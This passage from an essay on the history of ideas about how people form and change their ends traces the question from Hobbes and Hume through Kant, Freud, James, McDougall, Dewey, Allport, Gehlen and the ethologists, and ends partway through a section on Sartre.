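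Hobbes explains this by saying that people want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones. A farmer with enough to eat today wants a full barn, then a lock for the barn, then a say in who guards the village. Hobbes concludes that everyone has a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He doesn't think greed is the only cause, because even a person who might settle for a moderate amount of power needs more to keep what he has. Kings, who have the most power, secure it with laws at home and wars abroad, and then want something else, such as fame, ease or admiration.

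An Aristotelian could answer that Hobbes has reintroduced a last end, since he says that all voluntary actions tend towards getting and securing a contented life, which sounds like happiness. But his contented life consists only in continuing to get whatever one happens to want, so it can't help anyone decide what to want. His criticism of the last end also applies only partly to Aristotle, who thought of happiness as activity, not rest, and to Aquinas, who expected complete satisfaction only from the vision of God.

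On Hobbes's account, people's ends keep changing, but people don't choose them. He attributes differences in what people pursue to their passions and their beliefs about what causes what. Earlier in *Leviathan*, he compares thoughts to scouts and spies that find the way to the things desired. He also defines the will there as the last appetite in deliberation. If a woman wavers between staying in and going out, her will is whichever desire comes last before she acts. This leaves no room for the free will that Scotus described.

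### Hume: what reason cannot do

Hobbes had an image of thought working for desire, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) supplied an argument for it. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), sets out to show that reason alone can neither move the will nor oppose a passion. He uses "passion" for desires and emotions of every kind, including quiet ones. The argument runs:

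1. Reasoning is of two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning deals with relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning deals with matters of experience, especially what causes what.
2. Demonstrative reasoning affects action only by helping with questions about causes. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay off a debt.
3. Knowing what causes what moves a person only if she already cares about the cause or the effect.
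4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and reason has no impulse of its own. So reason cannot oppose a passion either.

Hume adds that a passion doesn't represent anything. He says that someone who is angry no more refers to another object than someone who is thirsty or more than five feet tall, so anger can't be false or contradict reason. This is hard to believe as it stands, because people are angry with someone about something. But Hume could rely on the weaker claim that a passion can be about something without being false when the world doesn't match it. For example, a desire for rain is about rain, but it isn't mistaken just because the day is dry.

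The first step is the most vulnerable because it leaves out any reasoning that ends in a verdict about what to do. If a person can work out that she ought to keep a promise, and working this out can move her, then Hume's list is incomplete, as Kant thought it was. In the appendix *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume challenges his opponents to say what reason finds wrong with ingratitude. If they point to the contrast between kindness received and harm returned, he replies that the same contrast holds when someone returns kindness for harm, which people admire. An opponent could still say that this relation is too simple, and that what matters is who owes what to whom.

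Hume also has an answer to everyday cases that seem to count against him, such as a student who turns down a third glass of wine because she has an exam in the morning. She appears to be using reason to resist a desire, but Hume would say that one desire has beaten another. He holds that some passions are so calm that people hardly feel them, and Wright (2012), in *Motivation*, highlights his point that people mistake these for reason. Hume's examples include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, which he calls instincts originally implanted in human nature. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he describes what people commonly call reason as a general, calm passion that takes a distant view. He might have said that when the Raiffas waited a week to see how they slept, they were giving their calm passions time to prevail.

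This makes his theory difficult to test. Whenever reason appears to move someone, he can attribute the action to a passion too faint to notice. He says that we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel, but the student's refusal is an effect his opponent would attribute to reason.

### Where the questions stop

Hume's other argument, the source of the regress argument, is about justification. In Hume's example, a man who exercises for his health can also say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure, because reasons cannot go on forever. Something must be desirable on its own account, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection".

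Hume doesn't think that every chain ends in pleasure or the avoidance of pain, though the example may suggest it. In the appendix he says that people want virtue for its own sake. In the *Treatise* he says that someone injured by another person often wants that person punished, regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself.

Aquinas also thinks that "why" questions stop, but at an end that the intellect recognises as good. So the fact that they stop is compatible with both his view and Hume's. Hume still needs his argument that reason alone cannot move the will in order to show that they stop at a sentiment rather than an insight.

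Hume allows that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgement. Otherwise, he says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer a good that one admits is smaller to a greater one. Here Hume differs somewhat from modern decision theory. Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, describes a thesis on which reason's primary task is to maximise utility by finding out how best to satisfy our desires. Hume's remark about the smaller good seems to give reason a more limited role, since a person could learn through reason that she was choosing the smaller good without her choice being contrary to reason.

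### How Hume's passions can change

People's ends can still change. Hume gives the example of someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. This may look like a change of means, since he presumably still wants something delicious, but the same kind of correction can also change a final end. Suppose Tom cares about a friend for the friend's own sake, believing him to be loyal, and then learns that the friend has been stealing from him for years. Tom may then stop caring about him. Hume could say that Tom used reason only to reject a belief on which his affection depended, not to judge the affection itself.

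Passions also change through habit and activity. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume describes a rich man who enjoys hunting partridges but would get no satisfaction from shooting crows, because only the partridges are fit to eat. He doesn't need the meat, but once he is absorbed in the chase, he comes to care about catching the birds and is upset when he fails. Schmidtz's scholar came to love writing in much the same way.

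A person who understood this could take up an activity in order to come to care about its end. On Hume's view, she would need an existing passion to start, such as boredom with her present life. She could not choose a final end by reason alone, but she would have some indirect control over what she will want in ten years.

### Rousseau: borrowing other animals' instincts

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778), a philosopher from Geneva, wondered whether human beings have any instinct peculiar to them. In *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1754), now usually known as the *Discourse on Inequality*, he imagines people living alone in forests before there was any society. He says he is setting facts aside and reasoning hypothetically, so his story is not evidence about how early humans lived.

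In the story, each species of animal has one instinct of its own. Human beings perhaps have none, but they take over the instincts of all the other animals by imitating them. They can therefore eat most of the foods that other species divide among themselves. Rousseau contrasts them with a pigeon that would starve beside a dish of the best meat and a cat that would starve on a heap of fruit or grain, though either could live on the food if it thought of trying it.

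Rousseau is wrong about the cat, which needs meat and could not live on grain even if it were willing to try it. City pigeons do eat meat, such as scraps of fried chicken. The contrast between humans and other animals is one of degree, and rats and crows fall nearer the human end. Copying another animal's diet also gives people only new objects for an old drive, since a man who learns from a bear to eat honey is still satisfying his hunger.

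Rousseau's claim about free agency goes further. He says that nature commands every animal and the animal obeys, while a human being feels the same push but is aware of being free to give in or resist. This freedom can do harm as well as good. An animal's appetite stops when its need is met, but people eat and drink themselves into fevers because "the will continues to speak when nature is silent."

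The feeling of being free is weak evidence of freedom. Hobbes could say that the man who resists his hunger has a second, stronger desire, perhaps to look strong or to please God, and mistakes acting on it for a free choice. Rousseau replies that physics may explain the senses and how ideas form, but cannot explain the power of choosing. His only argument is that people are aware of this power. He seems to know that this won't convince everyone, because he then turns to a difference that he says nobody can dispute.

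This is perfectibility, the faculty of self-improvement, which develops all the others with the help of circumstances. After a few months an animal is what it will be all its life, and its species is the same after a thousand years as it was in the first. Human beings pass on what they learn. There are exceptions among animals, such as the blue tits across Britain that began opening milk bottles in the twentieth century, though they have not developed the skill much further.

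Perfectibility affects ends because, as Rousseau points out, people's desires and fears come either from simple natural impulses or from their ideas of things. His early humans want food, sex and sleep. They fear pain and hunger but not death, because they don't know what death is. As their knowledge grows, so do their desires. In the second part of the *Discourse*, people gather in front of their huts to sing and dance. Each begins to notice the others and to want them to notice him, and they come to value public esteem.

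Rousseau could therefore accept much of what Hobbes says about restless ambition while denying that it is natural. He complains that philosophers who claimed to describe people in the state of nature were really describing people in society. In his own story, the dancers come to value esteem, quite possibly as a final end, without deliberating about it or deciding to, and Rousseau thinks this did them great harm. He finds it sad to admit that perfectibility may be the source of all human misfortunes. Even if he is right that human ends are open, it doesn't follow that people control how those ends change.

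### Kant: from instinct to choice

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) accepted much of this story but was more hopeful about where it led. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* describes Kant's essay "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786) as a reply to both Rousseau and the Bible. Kant retells the story of the Garden of Eden as an account of how people began to use reason. He calls the exercise a mere pleasure trip. Lenczewska explains in *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason* that Kant is describing one way reason could have emerged, and hopes this will show what reason is, even if events went differently.

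He begins with a couple who can already walk, talk and think, and who live in a mild climate with plenty of food and no predators. Instinct, which he calls the voice of God that all animals obey, guides them completely. Smell and taste tell them what to eat. They then go through four stages:

1. **Food.** One of them sees something that looks like food he has enjoyed, although instinct has not led him to it, and tries it. The fruit itself may be a trifle. By eating it he discovers that he can choose a way of living for himself, whereas other animals are bound to a single one.
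2. **Sex.** The fig leaf hides the body, and desire lasts longer when imagination has to supply what the eyes can't see. Lenczewska takes this to be the discovery that one person can gain power over another by manipulating desire. Kant also sees in it the beginnings of love and decency.
3. **The future.** People begin to expect and plan for what is to come. They also begin to worry about hard work and death, which Rousseau's early humans never did.
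4. **Human standing.** A human being comes to see himself as the end of nature, so that he may take a sheep's fleece for his own use. He also sees, if only dimly, that he may not use other people in that way, because they are his equals.

Kant says the first experience of choice was frightening. Instinct had directed human beings to single objects of desire, but now there were infinitely many, and they had no way of knowing how to choose among them. He compares their position to standing on the edge of an abyss, and says that once they had known freedom, they could not go back to obeying instinct.

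Hume's followers can fairly question whether the fruit example shows all this. When a hungry animal moves from one fruit to another that looks similar, its hunger has a new object, and reason has only helped to find it. Kant makes the much bolder claim that reason, helped by imagination, can invent desires that have no natural drive behind them, and even desires that go against nature. A Humean could explain why people learn to love chilli peppers, which burn the mouth, by appealing to curiosity or a taste for thrills, both of which are passions. Lenczewska also points out that Kant never explains why reason awoke when it did, or why it awoke at all.

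Two years earlier, in an essay on *Universal History*, Kant had defined reason as a creature's faculty of extending the purposes for which it uses its powers far beyond instinct. He says that reason recognises no limits to its projects but needs trial, practice and instruction, so human abilities develop fully only over many generations. Kant's German text, *Idee zu einer allgemeinen Geschichte in weltbürgerlicher Absicht*, adds that nature wanted human beings to have no happiness or perfection except what they provide for themselves through reason, free of instinct. This is close to Rousseau's perfectibility, but Kant adds a purpose. He argues that nature does nothing superfluous, so it must have given people reason so that they would use it in this way. Few people would now accept that premise, but a person can set ends for herself whether or not nature meant her to.

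In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that the capacity to set oneself an end, any end at all, distinguishes humanity from animality. Christine Korsgaard later built a theory of value on this idea. For Kant, setting an end is more than feeling a desire. A person may want a cigarette all afternoon without making it her end to have one. He also thinks that nobody can set an end for anyone else. Parents can make a boy practise the piano for an hour a day, but they can't force him to make it his end to play well.

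### Why happiness is a poor guide

Kant agrees with the older tradition that everyone wants happiness by a necessity of nature, but in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argues that the concept of happiness is too indeterminate to tell people what to do. Happiness would be the greatest possible well-being now and in every future condition. But people have to learn from experience what contributes to well-being, and nobody has experience of a whole life in advance.

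In Kant's examples, a man who wants riches may bring envy and anxiety on himself, and one who wants knowledge may only see more clearly the evils he can't avoid. Long life might mean long misery. Even good health can do harm, since illness has often kept people from excesses that would have ruined them. A person would have to know everything to be sure what would make him happy. He can only get advice based on what usually works, such as to eat sensibly, spend carefully and be polite. Kant concludes that prudence can counsel people but cannot strictly command them.

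These examples suggest that happiness is hard to predict, but it could still be determinate. If an all-knowing being could tell which life would make a man happiest, there is a fact that the man is too ignorant to find. Yet Kant also says that nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wishes for, and better forecasts probably wouldn't solve that problem. Even if Raiffa had known exactly how each day at Harvard and at Columbia would go, he might have had no settled view of how much an evening with old friends counted against a good week's research. If Petersen is right that such weights are estimates of what would make a person happy, Kant's examples imply that the estimates will be poor. But if Raiffa's idea of happiness was unsettled, there may have been no correct weights for him to estimate.

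Even if Kant's argument is right, happiness can still guide some choices. A person with toothache can see that she should go to the dentist without knowing what her best possible life would be. The argument counts more strongly against the idea that happiness could settle every choice between final ends. Happiness is least useful as a guide in large decisions about careers or children, where people most want guidance.

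### Ends that morality requires

Kant thinks that people can set any end whatever, but also that morality requires them to adopt some ends. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he names two: one's own perfection, which includes developing one's talents and moral character, and the happiness of other people. He leaves out one's own happiness because everyone has that end by nature, so it makes no sense to oblige people to adopt it. He also leaves out other people's perfection, because a person's perfection lies partly in setting her own ends according to her own idea of duty, which nobody else can do for her.

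Kant argues that some ends must be duties. He reasons that every action has an end, and that if no end were a duty, reason could recommend ends only as means to other ends. There could then be no categorical imperative, his term for a command that holds whatever a person happens to want. Hume would have accepted that conclusion, so the argument has force only for someone who already believes that some moral demands are unconditional.

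Kant gives two answers to the worry about freedom. The first is that the constraint comes from the person's own reason. Other people cannot make her adopt an end, but she can require it of herself, and he thinks she is freer the more she can be moved by the thought of duty and the less by physical pressure. The second is that these duties are wide, meaning that they require her to adopt an end but leave her some latitude in how, and how far, to pursue it. A woman with two free evenings a week may learn Portuguese or the cello, or spend one of them visiting a lonely neighbour. But she may not make it her policy to let all her abilities go to waste, or to care about nobody's happiness but her own.

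The answer about latitude is more convincing. The other answer depends on what freedom is. Scotus thought that a free will must be able to go either way at the moment it chooses. Kant denies that we can define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law. He defines it positively as the ability of pure reason to move a person to act, and he considers her capacity to act wrongly a kind of inability. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses. In the first sense, people are free only when they act rationally. In the second, they are equally free when they act wrongly, which they must be if anyone is to blame them for it. Required ends don't limit freedom in the first sense, because adopting them is part of acting rationally. In the second sense, a person is still able to reject them, though she is not morally permitted to.

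Even then, Kant leaves a good deal to choice. The duty to promote other people's happiness covers ends they have set for themselves, and they largely decide what counts as part of their happiness. If the lonely neighbour would rather play cards than talk about his health, the visitor should bring a pack of cards. She may refuse to help with things she thinks will do him no good, such as a fourth whisky, but she may not decide for him what would make him happy.

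## 1880 to 1953: drives whose objects can change

Kant thought that setting an end involves more than feeling a desire. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) doubted that reason plays an independent part in this, because he thought that drives guide people's reflection as well as their desires. Many philosophers and psychologists of the next two generations also started from drives or instincts, and they had to explain how people who share them could want such different things.

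### Nietzsche: what a drive makes people see

Nietzsche often writes as though drives were small people inside a larger one, who interpret the world, judge it and compete to be master. Some scholars take this literally, but Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, objects that it would explain very little. Saying that a woman contains smaller agents who evaluate and choose doesn't explain how she can evaluate and choose. Other scholars treat a drive as any settled tendency to behave in some way. That seems too broad a definition, since a settled tendency to forget one's keys doesn't involve evaluating anything.

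Katsafanas proposes that a drive is a disposition that shapes what a person notices, how she feels about it and what she thinks worth doing. He finds a model in Arthur Schopenhauer's account of sexual love. A lover thinks he is pursuing a uniquely wonderful woman who will make him happy. Schopenhauer thought that, without the lover knowing it, the reproductive drive makes her seem so wonderful, and that the drive's purpose is to produce a child, which the lover may not want.

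Nietzsche gives the example of someone laughing at us as we walk through a market. One person hardly notices, another gets angry and a third worries about it, depending on which drives are active. On Katsafanas's reading, a man with a strong aggressive drive will find occasions to express it even when nobody provokes him, for instance by taking a distracted cashier's manner as a snub. Thinking it over may only confirm his view that she deserved a rude remark, since he still sees her behaviour as a snub.

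This leaves little room for standing back from one's drives. In *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche suggests several ways to weaken a troublesome drive, such as avoiding anything that arouses it. But he adds that another drive motivates the attempt, and the intellect is only its tool. Katsafanas borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch that makes Nietzsche's claim harder to believe. A woman finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish. She suspects herself of jealousy and snobbery, looks again, and comes to see the same behaviour as fresh and youthful. She seems to have corrected her view by thinking about her own motives. Nietzsche could answer that another drive, perhaps a wish to be fair, started her thinking, but this is as hard to test as Hume's appeal to calm passions.

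People's ends can still change a good deal on this view, because drives take on new objects and their relative strength shifts. Nietzsche, for example, explains the composer Richard Wagner's development by saying that one drive became dominant. This is a kind of reweighting of drives, but Wagner didn't choose the weights from a standpoint independent of them.

### Freud: the aim and the object

The distinction between a drive's aim and its object comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *Drei Abhandlungen* (*Three Essays on the Theory of Sexuality*), Freud (1905) defined the sexual object as the person who attracts someone, and the sexual aim as the act that the drive presses towards. He needed both terms because people depart from the supposed norm in both object and aim.

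In his 1915 paper "Drives and Their Vicissitudes", Freud divided a drive into four parts. The source of a drive is a process in the body. Its pressure is the force with which it moves a person to act. Its aim is satisfaction, which comes from removing the stimulation at the source, and its object is whatever lets it reach that aim. Freud contrasted drives with stimuli from outside. A person can step out of a cold wind but can't step away from hunger, and eating relieves it only for a time.

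Freud held that the ultimate aim of a drive never changes, but that its object is the most variable thing about it and is not originally connected with it. The standard English translation renders his German word *Trieb* as "instinct", which is misleading because people usually think of an instinct as having its object built in.

Whether a drive's aim is fixed depends on what an aim is. If it is satisfaction, as in the 1915 paper, then every drive has the same aim, and the claim that aims are fixed is close to trivial. Freud then has to tell drives apart by their sources. If the aim is an activity, as it was in 1905 and as Katsafanas understands it, the claim is more interesting but doubtful. Freud thought that a desire to look at others could turn into a desire to be seen, and that sexual energy could be redirected into painting or research, which he called sublimation. Painting is not a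 sexual activity. Freud could say that it gives the painter some of the same satisfaction, but he would need evidence besides the fact that she keeps painting.

Freud therefore thought that an old drive could take any number of new objects. He also thought that people have little choice over which ones, since many of their most important attachments form in childhood and outside their awareness.

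### James: too many instincts

Rousseau had suggested that human beings perhaps have no instinct of their own. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that they have more instinctive impulses than any other animal, and that this is why their behaviour looks so free.

He thought of an instinct as an impulse that a particular perception sets off, much as dust sets off a sneeze. A broody hen sits on her eggs because they strike her as the thing to sit on, not because she wants chicks, just as people eat because dinner tastes good and hardly ever because it is useful. But an animal with a memory can perform an instinctive act blindly only once, because afterward it has some expectation of what will follow. A rat that has escaped from a trap may feel both the pull of the bait and fear of the trap.

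James adds that nature gives the higher animals opposite impulses towards the same things. A fish bites at every worm because most worms aren't on hooks. A bird or a mammal is both curious and timid towards a stranger, which may be a friend or a rival, and small differences in the situation decide which impulse it acts on. The animal appears to lead "a life of hesitation and choice" because its instincts block one another. James agrees with Hume that reason cannot stop an impulse by itself, but can only draw a conclusion that arouses an opposing one.

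This explains hesitation better than it explains choice. If the stronger impulse always wins, hesitation is only the time the contest takes. Scotus's example of an angel with two inclinations has the same problem. James believed in free will, but elsewhere in the book he defended it by appealing to the effort of attention, not to the number of instincts.

He also describes two ways in which instincts change. Habit narrows an instinct to the objects that first triggered it, and many instincts appear at a certain age and then fade. His best evidence comes from the naturalist Douglas Spalding, whose day-old chicks ran after him and went on following him when they were older. Spalding kept three other chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and when he took off the hoods, they fled from him in terror. They had had no bad experience of people, so the change must have come from their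 own development. James concludes that most instincts exist to give rise to habits, which remain once the instincts have gone.

James's evidence about people is much weaker. He says that a boy who misses the age for games will probably be sedentary for life, and that people get practically no new ideas after twenty-five outside their own business. People who take up the piano or birdwatching at fifty are counterexamples, though James dismisses such exceptions in advance as proving the rule. Still, if a habit can outlast the instinct behind it, a person may keep pursuing something that no longer serves any original drive. That would allow for new final ends as well as new objects for existing drives.

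### McDougall: instincts as prime movers

The British psychologist William McDougall agreed with James that human beings have many instincts, but he thought that they never fade into habit. In his view, instincts supply the ends of everything people do. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), he also denied that instincts are reflexes. An obstacle can stop a reflex, but an animal following an instinct tries harder when it meets an obstacle.

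McDougall divides an instinct into three parts: a readiness to notice certain things, an emotion, and an impulse to act. Experience can greatly alter what sets an instinct off. Birds on an uninhabited island show no fear of the first people to land there, but after the visitors have fired their guns a few times, the birds fly off at the sight of a person. Experience can also alter the movements. An angry man may learn to box, to reach for a pistol or to keep his hands in his pockets. McDougall thinks that the emotion at the instinct's core stays the same, and that the man's heart will pound whichever he does.

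He allows that habits can also move people, but says they form only in the service of instincts. Without instincts, he argues, a person would lie as still as a clock without its mainspring.

Even if this is right, it shows only that nobody would start doing anything without instincts. Instincts could still be a launching pad like the one Schmidtz describes, without setting the end of everything a person does later. McDougall also needs to claim that habits never become independent of instincts, and he supports this mainly by pointing out that habits could not have formed without them.

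McDougall's theory allows new means, new objects and some recombination, because several instincts can blend or attach to the same person or idea. A father may feel tenderness, pride and fear for his daughter at once. But in this theory every final end still comes at least partly from an instinct.

### The attack on instincts

By 1920, writers were using instincts to explain almost any behaviour. They attributed churchgoing to a religious instinct and stamp collecting to an acquisitive one. The American psychologist Knight Dunlap complained in 1919 that psychologists grouped actions into instincts according to purposes they had read into the actions. Two years later Zing-Yang Kuo, then a student at Berkeley, argued that calling behaviour instinctive was a way to avoid finding out how it had developed.

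Others wanted to keep the word "instinct" but narrow it. In *A Functional Interpretation of Human Instincts* (1920), J. R. Kantor reserved it for simple, direct responses to specific stimuli, which he separated from the complicated conduct that grows out of them. The sociologist Luther Bernard set a similar test in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, a textbook with the same title as McDougall's. He counted a response as instinctive only if both it and its stimulus were specific and it depended on inherited neural connections. In his earlier book *Instinct* (1924), he examined several supposed instincts and argued that they were largely acquired. By Bernard's test there is no single instinct of motherhood, since rocking a baby, sterilising a bottle and saving for school fees have no inherited movement in common.

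McDougall had an answer to this, because he never claimed that the movements were fixed. He thought these actions shared a tender emotion and an impulse to protect. But then he needed a way to identify that impulse apart from the actions it was supposed to explain. For anger and fear, he could point to a pounding heart or a flushed face. He had less to point to for acquisition and construction, which were also on his list, because by his own admission they have no well-defined emotion of their own.

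The critics discredited the word "instinct" more than the idea behind it. In a later addition to *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall remarked that American psychologists who avoided talk of striving were now writing about "drives", "fundamental urges" and even "purposes". But attributing stamp collecting to an urge to collect stamps explains it no better than attributing it to an instinct does.

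### Dewey: impulses without fixed ends

The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar complaint in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), where he compared instincts to nature's supposed horror of a vacuum. In both cases, he thought, people had mistaken a description of what happens for a force that makes it happen.

Dewey thought that an impulse gets much of its character from its surroundings. A child who rages at bigger children gets hurt, but if he rages at smaller ones, he gets his way and learns that anger is a means to power. Dewey denied that the same force of anger is behind both cases. He also thought that fear of the dark, fear of the dentist and the new fear of bombs from aeroplanes were different in kind. He goes too far when he argues from the fact that no two situations are exactly alike, because no two nails rust in exactly the same way and chemists can still explain rust.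 He is more convincing when he says that what a frightened or angry person does next depends on more than the fear or anger.

Dewey held that an impulse may explode, stay suppressed and cause trouble later, or combine with other activities into something lasting. A gust of anger, for example, can turn into a settled determination to put right an injustice. He called impulses the pivots on which people reorganise their activities, because they can send old habits in a new direction. He used this against conservatives who said that war was rooted in human nature, arguing that the resistance to change comes from the inertia of habit.

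Dewey also thought that people revise their ends while working out how to achieve them. His *Theory of Valuation* (1939) retells a comic story by Charles Lamb in which a house burns down with some pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, lick their scorched fingers and discover roast pork. From then on, whenever they want some, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey points out that this would not be absurd if an end's value did not depend on the means. Once the owners consider that each meal destroys a house, they may look for a less destructive way to cook a pig or decide that they would rather have the house.

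A defender of the regress argument could say that the owners judge the pork by a further end, since they want somewhere to live. Dewey would accept that people always take some ends for granted when they judge other ends, but he denied that these must always be the same ones. The owners could later ask whether a house is worth having if they would do better moving about with their animals. Dewey therefore allows people to reweight their ends, make them more specific and form new final ones, and he gives deliberation a larger role in shaping ends than anyone else in this period.

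### Allport: means that become ends

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that both McDougall and Freud made too much of where motives come from. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, just as a full-grown tree is no longer fed by the seed it grew from.

His examples include a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though his careful work loses him money. A mother didn't want her child and at first looked after him for fear of what the neighbours would say. Years later he is a disgrace to her and a drain on her savings, but she still won't give him up.

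Allport took the idea partly from the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who had written that a "mechanism" for satisfying a drive could itself become a drive. He also credited James's view that instincts turn into habits, but overstated it by saying that an instinct appears only once in a lifetime. James had made exceptions for feeding, mating and rearing young.

McDougall could easily explain the mother by saying that she had a parental instinct all along and that caring for the child aroused it. The craftsman is harder for him to explain, because nobody has an instinct for neat joints. He could appeal to an instinct of self-assertion and say that the man takes pride in his work. But the man may do his best work on the back of a drawer, which nobody else will see. If McDougall says that the man is asserting himself in his own eyes, it is no longer clear how the two theories differ. Scrooge's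 change of heart presented the same difficulty.

Allport also cites experiments in which rats kept up a habit after its original cause had gone. In one, Olson applied collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, to rats' ears twice, four days apart. After a month he could see no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than untreated rats did. In others, rats that had learned a task when hungry went on performing it when they were full. These results don't show that the rats had a new end. To show that, we would want to know what they did when something got in the way, for example whether they found another way to clean their ears. Studies of people who were interrupted in a task provide better evidence, because many of them went back to it despite considerable opposition. But the tasks were often trivial, and finishing a small job is very different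 from having a lifelong love of the sea.

If Allport is right, people can acquire new final ends as well as new objects for old drives. People usually don't choose these ends. In another of his examples, a student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

### Gehlen: too few instincts

James thought that people hesitate because they have too many instincts, but the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) thought that they have too few. In *Der Mensch* (*Man*, 1940), he compares human beings with animals whose bodies and instincts suit a particular environment. A tick, for example, climbs a stalk and drops when it smells the butyric acid on a mammal's skin. Human beings have no fur or claws, and hardly anything they encounter prompts such a specific action.

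Gehlen thought that human drives were no longer tied to fixed triggers. People have more drive than their immediate needs require, and they can delay acting on a need. A hungry farmer can leave his seed corn alone until spring. Gehlen called this openness to the world, a phrase he took from the philosopher Max Scheler, and he regarded it as both a burden and an advantage. People would be overwhelmed if they had to decide everything afresh each day. Institutions such as marriage, law and religion relieve them by settling many of these decisions in advance.

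Gehlen's explanation and James's both predict that people will hesitate, so it isn't obvious how to choose between them. They differ over what should happen when a person first meets something important to survival. James expects definite impulses, possibly several at once, and he lists sucking, grasping and biting among the things babies do untaught. Gehlen could reply that such reactions are few and mostly confined to infancy. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described one that he thought lasted into adult life. A large head, big eyes and round cheeks make people feel tender towards a baby, and also towards a puppy or a doll. If he was right, people have some built-in triggers, but these leave a great deal undecided, including whether to have children.

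Gehlen was a conservative who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and he thought that people should on the whole submit to the institutions they have. This doesn't follow from his account of drives, because even if drives need some shape, that doesn't show which shape is best. Dewey also thought that impulses were plastic, but he concluded that people should be more willing to rebuild their institutions.

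Gehlen held that drives can take on new objects and combine in new ways. He later added, in *Urmensch und Spätkultur* (1956), that an institution can outgrow the need that started it and become something people value for its own sake. New final ends can therefore arise, but a society produces most of them and its members grow up with them.

### Lorenz, Lehrman and the word "innate"

Lorenz was one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. He thought each species inherits certain patterns of movement and the mechanisms that release them when the right stimulus appears. If an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, she hooks her bill over it and draws it back. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she often keeps drawing her bill towards the nest. Ethologists called such behaviour innate, and their main test was to rear an animal alone and see whether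 the behaviour still appeared.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this in 1953, in "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior". He said the important question was what the animal had been isolated from. A rat reared alone can still handle and lick its own body, and a chick in the egg is still exposed to its own heartbeat. Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in the shell and reported that the heartbeat first rocks the head up and down. Later the head moves by itself, the beak opens as it does so, and the chick swallows. Lehrman suggested that pecking might grow out of these movements. If it did, calling it innate would hide the process that scientists ought to study.

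He also cited an experiment on nest-building. The psychologist Bernard Riess had reared rats with nothing they could carry about, not even solid food. When he later gave them strips of paper, they scattered it and didn't build nests. It looked as though rats had to learn to build by handling things. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt replied that Riess had put his rats in an unfamiliar cage, where even an experienced rat will explore before it builds. When Eibl-Eibesfeldt tested inexperienced rats in their home cages, many built nests.

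Lorenz gave his fullest reply in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). He argued that even a complete account of how pecking develops would not explain why it suits the food a chick will find after hatching. Either the chick has learned about its surroundings or natural selection has fitted its species to them. A male stickleback reared alone will attack a model with a red underside, although it has never seen a rival's red belly. Lorenz said that the information must have come from the species' evolution, and he proposed to use "innate" for behaviour that depends on such information.

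Niko Tinbergen, another leading ethologist, conceded more. In 1963 he accepted that calling behaviour innate tended to discourage people from studying its development. He thought it safer to ask whether a difference between two animals came from their genes or their surroundings. In 1970 Lehrman said that he and Lorenz had partly been answering different questions. Lorenz wanted to know why a species has a piece of behaviour, and Lehrman wanted to know how it develops in each animal. Lehrman had a good case that answering the first question does not answer the second. But he had not shown that the stickleback learns what a rival looks like, and Lorenz's question about where the fit comes from was fair.

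Neither question is about whether an animal or a person can change. McDougall had treated these matters as one by defining instincts as tendencies that nobody can acquire or get rid of. Babies like sweet things without being taught, but an adult who gives up sugar in her tea may come to dislike it after a few months. Her accent, which she learned entirely from other people, may be much harder to lose.

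## 1943 to 2009: choosing ends without a given nature

Gehlen thought that human drives leave a great deal undecided, and the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980) went further, arguing that they leave everything undecided. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he argued that nobody has a human essence before she starts choosing, and that even hunger or fear moves her only in light of ends she has already chosen.

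### Sartre: no motive without a project

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) says that believers think of God as making human beings the way a craftsman makes a paper-knife, knowing beforehand what it is for. Atheists such as Diderot, he says, dropped God but kept the idea of a human nature. Sartre argues that without a designer there is no such nature, and a person is only what she makes of herself. That doesn't follow, because a thing can have a nature without a designer, just as hearts pump blood even if there is no God who designed them to.

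Sartre's argument about motives is better. In *Being and Nothingness* he points out that a crag which blocks one traveller's way may be just what another came to climb. He thinks the same is true of a person's own feelings. After hours of walking, a hiker throws down his rucksack and says he is too tired to go on. His companions are just as tired but keep going. One of them enjoys the tiredness as part of getting to know the mountain. Sartre concludes that tiredness can't explain why the hiker stopped. He stopped because of how he regards effort and his own body in general, and could have gone on only by changing that.

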